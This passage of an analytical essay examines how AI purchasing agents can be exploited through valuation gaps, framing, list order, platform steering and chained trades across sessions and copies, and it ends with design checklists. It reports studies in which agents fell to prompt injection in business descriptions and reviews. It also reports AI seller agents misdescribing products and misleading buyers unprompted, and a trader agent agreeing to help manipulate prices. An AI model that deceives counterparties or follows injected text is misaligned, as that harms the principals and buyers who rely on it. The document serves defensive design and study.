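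The pairs of descriptions most closely resemble a change of frame. Gemini gave a 3% chance that direct conflict between India and Pakistan would cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027, but a 10% chance that the death toll would "reach four figures". A trader could make 7 cents on each ticket. With Gemma and Qwen, the same change lowered the probability from 20% to 10%, so a counterparty could not assume that a wording that works on one model will work on another.

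But Filbry and colleagues count any difference as a violation and report only one answer per question, even though the models answer partly at random, so some of their Dutch books may be noise. They also treat "block" and "strike down" as equivalent in a question about courts and restrictions on postal ballots. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so Qwen may have been right to distinguish them when it gave 70% to "block" and 60% to "strike down". Two descriptions make a fair test only if bets on them would pay out in exactly the same cases.

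### From probabilities to choices

A test of preferences has to make the model choose, and these models stated probabilities without betting on them. An agent that states a probability may still refuse a bet at that price or demand a margin first. Its forecasts also don't show what it would pay for headphones, which depends on how it weighs sound quality against price.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation. The models had to reply with a single letter, without reasoning first. Every model preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, and cycles like Mr. S.'s were rare. When two choices among three portfolios implied a third, eleven of the models made the implied choice at least 95% of the time, and Claude 4.5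 Haiku did so 86% of the time.

However, the researchers averaged over the two possible orders of the options before they looked for cycles. This suited their purpose, but it removes the cycles that a counterparty could create by changing the order. They also tested order directly by showing seven open-weight models each pair of portfolios in both orders. When one portfolio had both higher return and lower risk, position never determined a model's choice. When one offered more return and the other less risk, the models picked the same position both times in 14% of pairs. The figure was 42% when the two portfolios were about equally attractive. Picking the same position both times means preferring A to B in one order and B to A in the other, which is the reversal that a two-item money pump requires.

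Buchanan and Foster write in their main text that this bias has no economic consequence because it appears only when the two portfolios are identical. The 14% contradicts that. The size of the consequence needs a separate estimate, because a choice between two nearly equal options can reverse even if the valuation gap is tiny. Their results allow a rough one. For Qwen 3 14B, being listed first adds 1.383 to a portfolio's score, and each extra percentage point of expected return adds about 0.632, so being listed first is worth about 2.2 percentage points of return. A counterparty that took the agent from A to B and back, each time listing first the portfolio it wanted the agent to choose, could therefore take up to about 4.4 points. For Gemma 4 31B, which favours the option listed second, the same calculation gives 0.8 points. These figures are averages over particular pairs of portfolios,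 and the direction of the bias in Qwen 3 8B reversed when the researchers drew the pairs at random.

Asking for an explanation before the choice raised the value of position, measured in points of return, in all four models where this was tried, each with 8 or 9 billion parameters. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from about 4.5 points to 14.4. These models do not represent the best reasoning models, but the result is a reason to test an agent with the same reasoning settings it will use when it trades.

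A counterparty can also add an option that is worse than all the others. When the researchers added such a portfolio to a choice between two, the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other changed for every model. The odds typically changed by a factor of about 1.2 for Llama 3.1 8B and about 15 for Gemma 4 31B.

The study comes closest to measuring a valuation gap between contexts in a check on wording. The researchers presented the same portfolios in their usual prose, in more neutral prose and in a compact list. They scored a portfolio with expected return *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, both in per cent, as *μ* − *β*(*μ*² + *σ*²), where *β* measures dislike of risk. Raising the standard deviation from 10 to 30 lowers the score by 800*β* points. For Llama 3.1 8B, that penalty was 7.3 points in the usual prose, 4.6 in the neutral prose and 0.1 in the compact list. A counterparty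 could sell this model a risky portfolio described in a compact list, then describe it in prose and buy it back for less. Gemma 4 31B was much steadier, with penalties between 3.5 and 4.0 points. The gap depends heavily on the model, so the designers have to measure it for the one they intend to use.

### Reading a gap from purchases

An agent's designers can look for inconsistency in its record of buying baskets of goods at different prices. Suppose that on Monday apples cost $2 and pears $1, and the agent buys four apples and one pear for $9. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and it buys one apple and four pears, also for $9. Each day it could have bought the other day's basket for $6. It has therefore shown that it prefers Monday's basket on Monday and Tuesday's on Tuesday, paying $3 more each time. A trader could buy each basket on the day it was cheap and sell it to the agent on the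 day it was expensive, making $6 of the $18 the agent spends.

The money pump index is the ratio of these two sums, here one third. Indices of this kind are above zero exactly when no sensible utility function could explain all the purchases. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, credits these indices to Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011) and to later work by Smeulders and colleagues. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* applies the measure to store scanner records of shoppers' purchases.

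Andrews prefers the critical cost efficiency index for training models, because the money pump index can jump when a purchase changes only slightly. If Tuesday's basket had cost a cent more on Monday than the agent spent that day, Monday's purchase would not show which basket the agent preferred, and the money pump index would be zero. If the basket had cost a cent less than the agent spent, the index would include the full $3 from Tuesday. The critical cost efficiency index is the fraction to which the agent's budgets must shrink before the contradictions disappear. In the example it is two thirds, since at any smaller fraction of $9 the agent could not have afforded the other basket. This index changes smoothly, which suits training, but it does not measure how much money the agent would lose.

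Both measures allow for changes in the agent's budget, which can hide a loss. Suppose the agent buys one bag of coffee in a week when coffee costs $1 and two bags the next week, when it costs $2. It spends $5 on three bags, but would have spent $4 if it had bought two at the lower price and one at the higher. These purchases count as consistent under both measures, because a person with more to spend in the second week might reasonably make them. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) uses a stricter test, under which a record contains a money pump whenever rearranging the purchases among the dates would have saved money. A record passes exactly when a single utility function explains it with a dollar worth the same at every date. That standard suits an agent making small purchases for a principal whose need for coffee has not changed, because a dollar saved in either week is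 worth about the same to the principal.

Andrews advises testing a model within one role at a time, because a model asked to play a forecaster and then an investor need not give matching answers. This is good advice for finding out whether a model has coherent preferences at all. But if a counterparty can change the role, for instance by addressing a purchasing agent as a collector, the designers need to know how much the agent's valuations differ between roles. They can give the agent the same budgets in both roles and compute the index for each role and for all the purchases together. If the index is zero for each role and well above zero for the combined record, the agent is consistent within each role, but a counterparty could still make money by switching between them.

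## Find out who can change the agent's context and at what cost

A counterparty can profit from a valuation gap only if it can produce the two contexts or wait for them to occur. To find out who can produce them, the designers can save everything the agent reads in a few typical sessions and label each piece with the party that wrote it or chose where it appears. They can then note what each party can change, what the change costs that party, and whether it profits from the trade. For an agent that shops online, the list might look like this.

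| Party | What it can change | Does it profit from the trade? | What a change costs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | The request and its wording | No, the principal pays | Nothing |
| Operator, the company that runs the agent | Standing instructions, tools, the model itself | Sometimes, through commissions or its own products | An edit to a prompt |
| Platform, which lists and ranks offers | Order, labels, number of results, when fees appear | Usually, through commissions and advertising | Little, beyond lost sales of other products |
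| Seller | Descriptions, claims, messages, speed of reply | Yes | A rewrite, an advertising fee, or a penalty for a false claim |
| Other agents | Messages, offers, descriptions of their own services | If they or their principals trade | The computing cost of a message |
| Third parties, such as reviewers | Reviews and other web pages | Not directly, but a seller can pay them | The effort of a post and the risk of its removal |

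A party with no stake in a trade can still sell its influence to a party that has one, as platforms do with sponsored slots. A flat fee adds to the switching cost *s*, and a fee on every sale adds to the trading cost *t*. Sellers may also lose human customers, because wording in a public listing that makes the agent value the product less before a buy-back will put off people too. A private message to the agent avoids this.

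### What a seller can change

ABxLab, a program developed at MIT, intercepts web pages and edits them before an agent reads them. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) used it to test 17 models in a mock online shop. The agent had two similar products open in separate tabs and had to put the better one in its cart. The researchers took 50 pairs of products and ten short messages, such as a claim of expert approval or a warning about limited availability. They put each message on the first product, the second, or neither, which gives 1,500 combinations. They repeated the test with pairs that had equal ratings, and again after setting the prices equal too.

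When ratings and prices were equal, a message raised the agent's chance of choosing a product by 53 percentage points for GPT-5, 56 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 62 for GPT-4o. Order also affected some models' choices, but in different directions. GPT-4.1 Nano nearly always chose the first product, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was 47 points less likely to choose a product it had viewed first. The effect on GPT-5 was too small to distinguish from chance.

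Thirty people each made 50 choices among the original pairs, whose prices and ratings differed, and the messages moved their choices by 9.9 points on average. Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are more susceptible than people on every dimension they measured, but their results for messages are mixed. On the same pairs, eight models moved more than people did, by up to 37 points for Claude Sonnet 4, and nine moved less. The agents did respond far more strongly than people to ratings and prices, but a cheaper or better-rated product is often the one the principal wants, so this isn't a framing effect. Some of the messages also changed the deal itself, by offering a second item free or ruling out returns, so the averages overstate the effect of wording alone.

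In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured directly how much money is at stake for a principal, which can't be read from a shift in probability alone. They showed a model two products with the same price, ratings and specifications, added one sentence to one product's description, and raised that product's price until the model recommended it only half the time. They alternated which product carried the sentence and which came first. The table gives the price increase, in per cent, that each sentence offset for a pair of headphones.

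| Model | Claim of over 10,000 buyers | Expert recommendation | Share who keep it, against share who return it | Low stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9 | 19.8 | 22.3 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.4 | 8.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet | 1.8 | 1.6 | 7.6 | 0 or less |
| Claude Haiku | 9.8 | 4.0 | 9.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.4 | 14.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The comparison between the sentence about buyers who keep the product and the one about buyers who return it is closest to a pure frame, because both sentences give the same fact. On an item priced at 100, GPT-4o would accept a price 22 higher for the favourable version, and a seller can swap the sentences almost for free. But GPT-4o saw the two versions side by side and might not value the product 22% less if it saw the unfavourable one alone, so this figure is only a first estimate of the valuation gap.

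The seller also has to know which model it is dealing with. At equal prices, Claude Sonnet chose the product with the low-stock warning only 19% of the time, so the warning reduced the seller's sales. Nova Micro, however, kept choosing products with strong popularity claims at more than double the price. Buecheler and colleagues interpret this as insensitivity to price and don't rank it as susceptibility to the claim. That is right for comparing claims, but the principal would overpay whichever explanation is correct.

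These sentences were plausible, and the researchers stipulated that they were true. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested outright manipulation in a simulated market built at Microsoft, with 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. The customer agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, messaged them and paid them. One of the six kinds of business description was an honest control. The other five used false credentials, invented popularity, fear of competitors, or a basic or strong prompt injection (text disguised as instructions to the agent).

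Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all the manipulation attempts. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, although the strong injection had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B were much more vulnerable, and injections often diverted all their payments to the manipulator. False credentials and invented popularity also worked on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-14B completed too few purchases to judge.

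A seller in this market could also gain by replying quickly. The web page for Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* reports that GPT-4o and Qwen3-4B always accepted the first offer they received, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 93% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 87% and GPT-OSS-20B 80%. These percentages are all rounded multiples of one fifteenth, so they probably rest on only about 15 choices per model. If the offers were alike, as the businesses were in a companion test of list order, the customer lost nothing by accepting the first one. The result doesn't show how much worse a first offer could be and still win.

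False claims cost a seller little unless someone penalizes them. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, simulated a market in which GPT-4o played both buyers and sellers. A seller earned $4 on an honestly described high-quality product and $6 on a low-quality one advertised as high-quality, which left the buyer $4 worse off. Nobody told the sellers to cheat, but when only buyers' ratings restrained them, they misdescribed the product in about 46 of 357 sales per run. The researchers then let sellers back a claim with a deposit, $8 for high quality, which a buyer could win by proving the claim false. Misdescribed sales fell to 14 of 462.

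The deposit makes lying more expensive. If buyers challenge a backed claim with probability *q*, a false claim earns the seller 6 − 8*q* dollars on average, which is less than the $4 earned honestly once *q* exceeds one quarter. The deposit suits claims about quality that a buyer can check after the sale. It would not stop a seller from choosing a true sentence, or the order of a list, for its effect.

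### What a platform can change

Platforms can set the order of offers at almost no cost, and with some models the order is enough to decide the sale. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between real New York hotels, each in two orders. Five models, all with at most 8 billion parameters, chose the first hotel 88% to 100% of the time. The rest weighed the hotels' attributes to some degree. In Buecheler and colleagues' headphone tests, the first position was worth at most 3.2% of the price for models that responded strongly to price, 14% for GPT-4o mini, and over 80% for Nova Micro and Llama 3.1 8B.

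These tests give the model all the options at once, and order can matter more when an agent has to search. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) had ten models answer questions about fictional people and events by searching a small set of documents. The first page of results contained one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral document. Moving the misleading document to the top raised the rate of wrong answers by 26 points for Claude Opus 5 and by 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither of these two models showed any effect of order when it received all the relevant documents in full.

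The agents in the search test could make only three calls to search or open documents, which made a first impression harder to correct. Even so, Claude Opus 5 never gave the wrong answer after opening the document that supported the right one, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol still did so 69% of the time. These results are a good reason to test a buying agent while it searches, although the test did not involve shopping.

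In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on shopping. They built nine mock marketplaces and gave agents requests that each had exactly one best product. Each task had two versions with the same products and prices. In one, the platform promoted a random set of worse products through sponsored slots, rankings, fees shown late and five other common techniques. Agents from five model families bought the best product 78.6% of the time without this steering and 17.3% with it.

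Position had a large effect on what the agents bought. When the researchers moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top and changed nothing else, purchases of it rose from 0 to 48 out of 60. Agents had already looked at that product in 45 of the 60 sessions before the move, so visibility alone cannot explain the rise. The effect of paid placement may depend on how the platform labels it. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that a "Sponsored" tag lowered a product's chance of selection, while a tag marking the platform's overall pick raised it a lot.

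More reasoning helped in the smaller marketplaces. In a mock general store with all the steering switched on, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product 52% of the time at low reasoning effort and 90% at high effort. But in a catalogue of 2,112 products, the same model at high effort bought the best product 90% of the time without steering and in none of 50 attempts with it. In all 50, it stopped on the first of 88 pages. Tests also differ on whether more capable models are safer. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) cites DECEPTICON, a study of deceptive web pages in which larger models were more susceptible.

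A platform can harm customers just by returning more results. When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from 3 to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 at minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

### Other agents and third parties

An agent that negotiates for a seller can try a different context on each buyer by writing each one a new message. It may also exaggerate without being told to. *Toolflation* (2026) found that seller agents inflated the descriptions of software tools they offered even when their instructions were neutral.

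However, misleading the other side does not always win a better deal. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), pairs of agents bargained over groceries. In some trials the seller knew both sides' price limits and the buyer knew only its own. The sellers often misled the buyers about their limits, yet with Claude Opus 4.7 on both sides the buyers captured 69% of the available gain and the sellers 28%. With GPT-5.5 the split was 59% to 41%. The informed agents tended to concede towards the other side's ambitious opening offers. Buyers may not keep this advantage, because agents that the researchers trained for profit struck better deals and were less honest.

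Third parties can change the agent's context through whatever else it reads. *SovereignPA-Bench* cites other researchers who documented prompt injection through shopping reviews. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, Shi, Fang and Chen (2026) inserted seven deceptive patterns into web pages, including targeted advertisements and redirects to other sites. The agents were highly susceptible to these patterns, and warnings in their instructions often failed to protect them.

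### The principal and the operator

A principal has no reason to exploit its own agent, but it can accidentally frame the agent's choice by how it words a request. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol for a product that was best on two qualities and varied only which quality the request mentioned first. Of the products it had inspected, the agent bought the one that was best on the first-named quality in 45 of 50 sessions with one order and 41 of 50 with the other. A seller who knows how the principal words its requests can exploit this without changing anything the agent reads.

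Instructions about the user can have a still larger effect. In an ABxLab test with six models, one line saying that the user distrusted experts nearly eliminated the effect of the persuasive messages, while a line saying that the user valued experts made the agents follow those messages almost every time. An agent that keeps notes about its user between sessions should therefore not let sellers' text into those notes. Instructions also affect negotiations, and Liang and Xu (2026) call the prompt a strategic lever in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*.

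The operator's interests matter because it writes the agent's standing instructions. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) cites a finding that an agent's treatment of sponsored listings depends on whom the operator instructs it to serve. LaMontagne, in *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, reports that MIT researchers distinguish agents supplied by a shopping platform from agents that users bring themselves. A platform that supplies the agent controls both the instructions and the listings, and it may also profit from the sale.

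An operator can also create a valuation gap by sending some sessions to a cheaper model to save money. Kireyev estimates that for one extra point of review score on a $250 hotel room, GPT-5.4 would pay $107 a night, GPT-5.4 Mini $222 and GPT-5.4 Nano $500. The same principal therefore ends up with different valuations in different sessions. A counterparty that can tell which model it is dealing with can exploit the gap without changing any wording.

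### No study has run a complete loop

These experiments show that sellers and platforms can cheaply shift an agent's choice. None tests whether the same counterparty can then shift the choice back and trade again, and no published experiment seems to have completed such a loop. ABxLab and CAVEAT end a trial once the agent has picked a product. Customer agents in Magentic Marketplace can pay but not sell, and buyers in the simulation by Lei and colleagues cannot resell.

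ABxLab tests part of this exploitation. It put the same message on one product in some sessions and on its rival in others. When prices and ratings were equal, many models preferred whichever product carried the message. But every session began with an empty cart, so no agent had to pay to exchange a product it had chosen in an earlier session.

*A Push Down the Mountain* (Margolin, 2026) tested an agent that could buy and sell the same thing repeatedly. Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small model, played a bank's silver trader in a simulation based on court records, and another bank's agent asked it six times per run to help move the price. The trader went along with 5% of the requests when the wording was neutral, 25% when the other agent stressed losses, and 33% when the other agent also made the trader responsible for preventing them. Stressing gains had no clear effect. The loss wording changed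 more than the framing, because it warned of a shared loss, although the trader held no silver in the sample update that Margolin prints.

The other agent used one framing throughout each run, and Margolin did not measure whether it could sell to the trader and buy back at a profit. The timing of the trader's responses suggests that it might be hard to exploit the trader repeatedly. The trader accepted 35 requests under the two loss framings, and 31 of these were among the first two requests of a run. Every run used the same order of requests, so the later ones may have been harder to accept. But if the framing lost its effect, a counterparty could get only a trade or two out of each session.

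## Check whether trades can be chained across a change of context

An agent with a large valuation gap may still never complete a loop, because it has seen the first trade by the time it is offered the last and may refuse. Frederic Schick raised this objection to money pumps in "Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps" (1986). As Levy recounts the objection in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (2014), Mr. S. may "get the drift" after two bribes and refuse to deal with the department head again. His preferences among the three jobs still form a cycle, but the pump stops, because it works only on someone who values each new trade as if the earlier ones had not happened.

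An agent can treat the price it paid for an item as evidence of the item's value and still follow the usual advice to ignore what it has already spent. Suppose it bought an item for 99 in a context where it valued the item at 100. It now values the item at 90 in a different context, and the counterparty offers 91. If the item really is worth only 90, the agent should sell, whatever it paid. But if nothing about the item or the principal's needs has changed since the purchase, at least one of the two valuations is wrong, and the agent has a reason to check before it sells.

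Levy also quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who remarked that anyone who sees a swindler coming can refuse to do business with him. Lewis concluded that the real fault is holding two contradictory opinions about the same transaction, whether or not anyone exploits them. But a principal who wants to keep its money cares more about the exploitation than the contradiction, so an agent that holds contradictory opinions but reliably recognises the swindler is good enough.

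### An agent that foresees every offer

An agent that looks back at its trades may notice the pattern only after it has lost money, but one that knows which offers are coming can avoid the loss. When the counterparty offers the item for 99, this agent works out that it would later sell the item for 91 and lose 8, so it declines.

However, a money pump that Wlodek Rabinowicz published in 2000 works even on an agent who plans ahead. Suppose the agent holds A, and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Over three rounds, the trader offers C for A, then B for C, then A for B plus a small fee, but repeats any offer the agent refuses. If the agent accepts the first offer, it can predict that it will also accept the next two and finish with A minus the fee. If it refuses, it will accept C in the second round and B in the third, and finish with B. It prefers A minus the fee to B, so it makes all three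 trades.

The argument's weakness is that it relies on the agent predicting that it would choose rationally after refusing the first offer. By the agent's own reasoning, a rational agent never refuses that offer, so a refusal would give it some reason to doubt that it would choose rationally afterwards. Without that prediction, the argument fails.

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) avoids the problem with the upfront fee that Mr. S. paid to keep his job. In its pump, every offer the agent would accept ends the trading, so the agent never has to trust its own judgement after a mistake.

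They also show how to make the fee as large as the trader likes. The trader announces a list of about 100 million offers, to be made in order until the agent accepts one. The agent works backwards from the end:

1. The last offer is to swap A for C at a cost of 1 cent. The agent would accept, because it prefers C to A.
2. The offer before that is B for 2 cents. The agent would accept this too, because it prefers B to C even at an extra cent.
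3. The offer before that is to keep A for 3 cents, which the agent prefers to B for 2 cents.
4. Each earlier offer moves one step around the cycle and costs one cent more, so the agent would accept that one as well.

The first offer on the list is to keep A for $1,000,000.02. The agent pays after hearing only this offer, although it could have kept A for free by refusing every offer.

This proof assumes that the agent's preferences stay the same throughout, and that it would always pay another cent for the option it prefers, however much it was already paying. The proof does not directly cover an agent whose preferences change with context, but a change of context can replace the cycle. Suppose the agent already owns the item and values it at 100 in its present context. The counterparty asks for a fee of 8 to leave the agent alone. If the agent refuses, the counterparty will move the agent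 to the other context and offer 91 for the item. The agent knows that it would then value the item at 90 and sell. By its present valuation, the agent ends up with 92 if it pays the fee (the item's 100 minus 8) and 91 if it refuses. So it pays, and the counterparty earns 8 without paying for a switch of context.

A longer list of offers raises this fee too. Suppose the counterparty plans to make the same two offers later, but first offers 83 for the item in the second context. The agent would accept, because it expects to pay the fee of 8 otherwise, and the item minus that fee is worth only 82 to it in that context. In the first context, the agent would foresee this sale and pay 16 to be left alone, because keeping the item after paying 16 is worth 84 to it, which is more than the 83 it would get from the sale. Each further pair of offers adds another 8 to the fee.

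The agent has to believe the counterparty would carry out the plan, and few real counterparties would announce one. But the example shows that foresight does not protect an agent that cannot prevent its own bad trades. An instruction never to sell the item would have protected this agent at no cost. The philosopher Edward McClennen suggested that people can protect themselves in a similar way, by resolving in advance to avoid any trade that would lead to their exploitation.

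### What people learn from losing

Nobody seems to have run a complete loop of trades on an AI agent, but researchers have done so on people. They used preference reversal, in which someone chooses one bet over another but puts a higher price on the bet they rejected. The two contexts are the questions "Which would you rather play?" and "What is it worth to you?"

The psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein tried a loop of trades on a student in an interview transcribed by Lichtenstein and Slovic. The safe bet gave him 35 chances in 36 of winning 400 points and one chance of losing 100. The long shot gave him 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600 points and 25 chances of losing 150. On average, the bets were worth about 386 and 385 points. He had chosen the safe bet all three times, but he had most recently priced it at 400 points and the long shot at 550.

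Lichtenstein sold him the long shot for 550 points, swapped it for the safe bet, and bought that back for 401, so he lost 149 points. Before the last trade, he remarked that he was losing money, but he went ahead anyway. After one round, he understood that she could repeat the loop indefinitely. He still did not feel that a price below 400 would be right for the long shot, and he said he would be happier playing the safe bet. He had noticed the pattern, as Schick expected, but his preferences stayed inconsistent.

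Such reversals are common. *Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) reviews the early experiments. In one from 1971, Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic let people play for real money. People chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher in 32.1% of cases, and did the opposite in only 4.8%. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott then set out to discredit the finding as it applied to economics. In their 1979 experiment, 70% of choices of the safe bet conflicted with the person's prices when the bets were real, compared with 56% when participants received a flat payment.

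Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, concluded that these results arose mainly because people valued the bets differently when they set a price than when they chose, and in particular because they overpriced long shots. They found that cyclic preferences like Mr. S.'s, which need no change of context, could not adequately explain the results. A trader can therefore produce either context just by asking for a price or a choice.

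Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, forced people whose choices and prices conflicted through cycles of trades that lost them money (money pumps). The subjects soon learned to give answers that nobody could exploit, and they applied the lesson to new pairs of bets. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality spillovers*, found that this consistency carried over to imaginary bets on experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear, where inconsistency cost nothing. The main change was that people lowered their prices for long shots. In a later experiment by Cherry and Shogren, explaining money pumps with hypothetical examples had similar effects, even though people lost no money themselves.

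Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, doubted that ordinary trading teaches the same lesson. Outside confidence tricks, people rarely meet a trader who takes their money through such an obvious loop of trades. They probably avoid those tricks through simple habits, such as ignoring unsolicited offers, rather than through consistent preferences.

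To test this, Loomes and colleagues put 175 students into 33 trading groups and had them buy and sell two bets in repeated auctions. The long shot had a 19% chance of paying £18, and the safe bet had an 81% chance of paying £4. In each round, the students stated the prices at which they would trade, and the middle response in the group set the market price. They then learned the price and whether they had traded. Each auction had six rounds. At the end of the session, each student chose between the two bets, but no one ran a loop of trades against the students.

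| | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Students who chose the safe bet but asked more to sell the long shot | 49 | 42 |
| Students who chose the safe bet but would pay more for the long shot | 39 | 41 |
| Average selling price minus average buying price, long shot | £1.46 | £0.53 |
| Average selling price minus average buying price, safe bet | £0.60 | £0.40 |

Trading brought the students' buying and selling prices closer together, but the reversals persisted. Reversals in one direction fell from 49 students to 42, but reversals in the other rose from 10 to 19, so the total went up slightly.

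The averages also give a rough idea of what a trader could have earned. In the first round, students would pay up to £3.93 for the long shot and would sell the safe bet for £3.49. A trader who sold the long shot to someone with these limits, swapped it for the safe bet and then bought the safe bet back would have made 44p. By the sixth round, the figures were £3.61 and £3.15, for a profit of 46p. Students had become less willing to overpay for the long shot, but more willing to sell the safe bet cheaply. The estimate is rough because the averages include students who chose the long shot and would have refused the swap, but it suggests that market experience can reduce the margin that protects people from loops as quickly as it corrects their prices.

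### Separate sessions and many copies

An AI agent can look back as Lichtenstein's student did only if it can see its earlier trades. A new session without shared memory may be offered 91 for an item in the principal's stock that it values at 90, with no record that another session paid 99 for it an hour earlier. Such a session meets Schick's condition by design. It also can't learn from its losses the way Chu and Chu's subjects did unless somebody records them and passes the lesson on, perhaps by adding it to the agent's instructions.

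The trades in a loop can also be split among copies of an agent instead of happening in successive sessions. Suppose a company uses many copies of the same agent to manage stock at its branches. Some copies buy 1,000 items at 99 each in one context, while others sell 1,000 of the same items at 91 each in another. The company ends up with as many items as before and 8,000 less money, although no copy has completed a loop.

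Every trade looks good to the copy that makes it. Buyers pay 99 for each item they value at 100, and sellers receive 91 for each item they value at 90. If each copy reports its gain, the reported profits total 2,000. The trades can also happen at the same time, so that there is no earlier trade to look back at.

This resembles a money pump by the philosopher Tom Dougherty, which Gustafsson and Rabinowicz discuss. The agent starts with one unit each of A, B and C. The trader offers to let it swap a unit of A for one of C, a unit of C for one of B, and a unit of B plus a fee for one of A. If the agent's preferences do not depend on how many units it holds, it prefers to accept each swap whatever it does about the other two. After all three swaps, it has its original goods minus the fee, and it never had to predict its own choices.

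Gustafsson and Rabinowicz object that this requires each choice to leave the later ones unaffected, which is doubtful for a person because someone who has chosen badly once may choose badly again. The objection is much weaker for separate copies of an AI agent, since one copy's trade need not affect how another copy reasons.

Telling every copy about the whole scheme might not help either. Suppose a buyer values the items at 100 and knows the other copies will sell 1,000 of them at 91 whatever it does. By its valuation, those sales lose the company 9,000, and buying 1,000 items at 99 recovers 1,000 of that, so it has good reason to buy. The sellers, who value the items at 90, think that the buyers are overpaying by 9,000 and that their own sales recover 1,000. Each group is doing the best it can by its own valuation, given what the other will do. To prevent the loss, someone has to be able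 to stop both groups' trades or make them use the same valuation.

Designers can test how much memory protects an agent by running the same loop in a single session, in a new session with the record of earlier trades, and in a new session without it. In each case, they sell the agent an item in one context and offer to buy it back for less in the other. They should also include some items that have lost value since the purchase. Otherwise an agent could pass by refusing every sale below what it paid, which would be expensive if prices fell.

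### A checklist for chained trades

1. Can the agent resell, return, exchange or cancel what it buys? An agent with no authority to sell can still complete a loop by returning goods. If it pays 99 and then values the item at 90 in another context, it will accept a refund of 94. The shop has the item back and has made 5. Fees for changing a flight or a hotel booking can have the same effect. If the agent can do none of these things, it may still overpay, but nobody can take it round a loop.

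2. May the agent both buy and sell the same kind of thing? The answer has to cover all copies that trade for the principal. A purchasing agent in one department and an agent that sells surplus stock in another can complete a loop between them.

3. Do sessions share a record of their trades, with prices? The record has to reach each session before it trades. An update every night would be too late for copies that buy and sell on the same afternoon.

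4. How much can the agent spend, and what counts towards the limit? Suppose the limit is 990 and each round consists of buying at 99 and selling at 91. If all purchases count, the agent can complete ten rounds and lose 80. If the money from each sale restores its budget, it can complete 112 rounds and lose 896. A separate limit for each session gives little protection if the counterparty can keep opening new ones.

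5. Does anyone review total losses? Someone who checked the trades one at a time would have approved every purchase and sale by the company's copies. The reviewer has to combine the accounts of all copies, then compare the principal's goods and money at the start and end of the period. If the copies lose 8,000 a day, a daily review can catch the problem after 8,000, while a weekly one may not catch it until the loss has reached 56,000.

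## Allow for competition between counterparties

The company's copies bought at 99 and sold at 91 because they had no better offers. Suppose anyone can buy or sell the same item elsewhere for 95. In the first context, rival sellers would undercut each other until the price was close to 95. In the second, rival buyers would outbid each other until they were paying nearly 95. The copies would still value the item at 100 in one context and 90 in the other, and they would still trade in a loop, but the loop would cost the company almost nothing.

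### Why a loop costs nothing at market prices

In the 2007 version of their paper, Yariv and Laibson proved that no consumer in a competitive equilibrium makes a series of trades that only shrinks her wealth. This holds even if her preferences change from one date to the next and she is completely wrong about how she will behave later. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, spell out two conditions for this result. She must know current and future prices, which stay fixed, and her preferences must be time-separable, meaning that the value she puts on one day's consumption does not depend on what she consumes on other days.

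Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, describes a consumer called Naif, who starts with three units to consume on day one, two on day two and one on day three. On day one she maximises ln *c*₁ + ½(ln *c*₂ + ln *c*₃), so she wants equal amounts on days two and three, and she expects to want the same on day two. But on day two she maximises ln *c*₂ + ½ ln *c*₃, so she wants twice as much that day as on day three. The table shows her holdings for the three days if she deals with traders who have no rivals, and if she trades in a competitive market where a unit has the same price whichever day it is for.

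| | Traders without rivals | Competitive market |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the first trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After the second trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

A trader without rivals makes each offer just good enough for Naif to accept, and she loses about 0.33 of her six units over the two trades. In the market she changes her mind in the same way but ends up where she started. A swap at market prices never changes the total value of what she holds, so she could finish with less of everything only by leaving some of that value unspent. She wouldn't do that, because she always wants to consume more.

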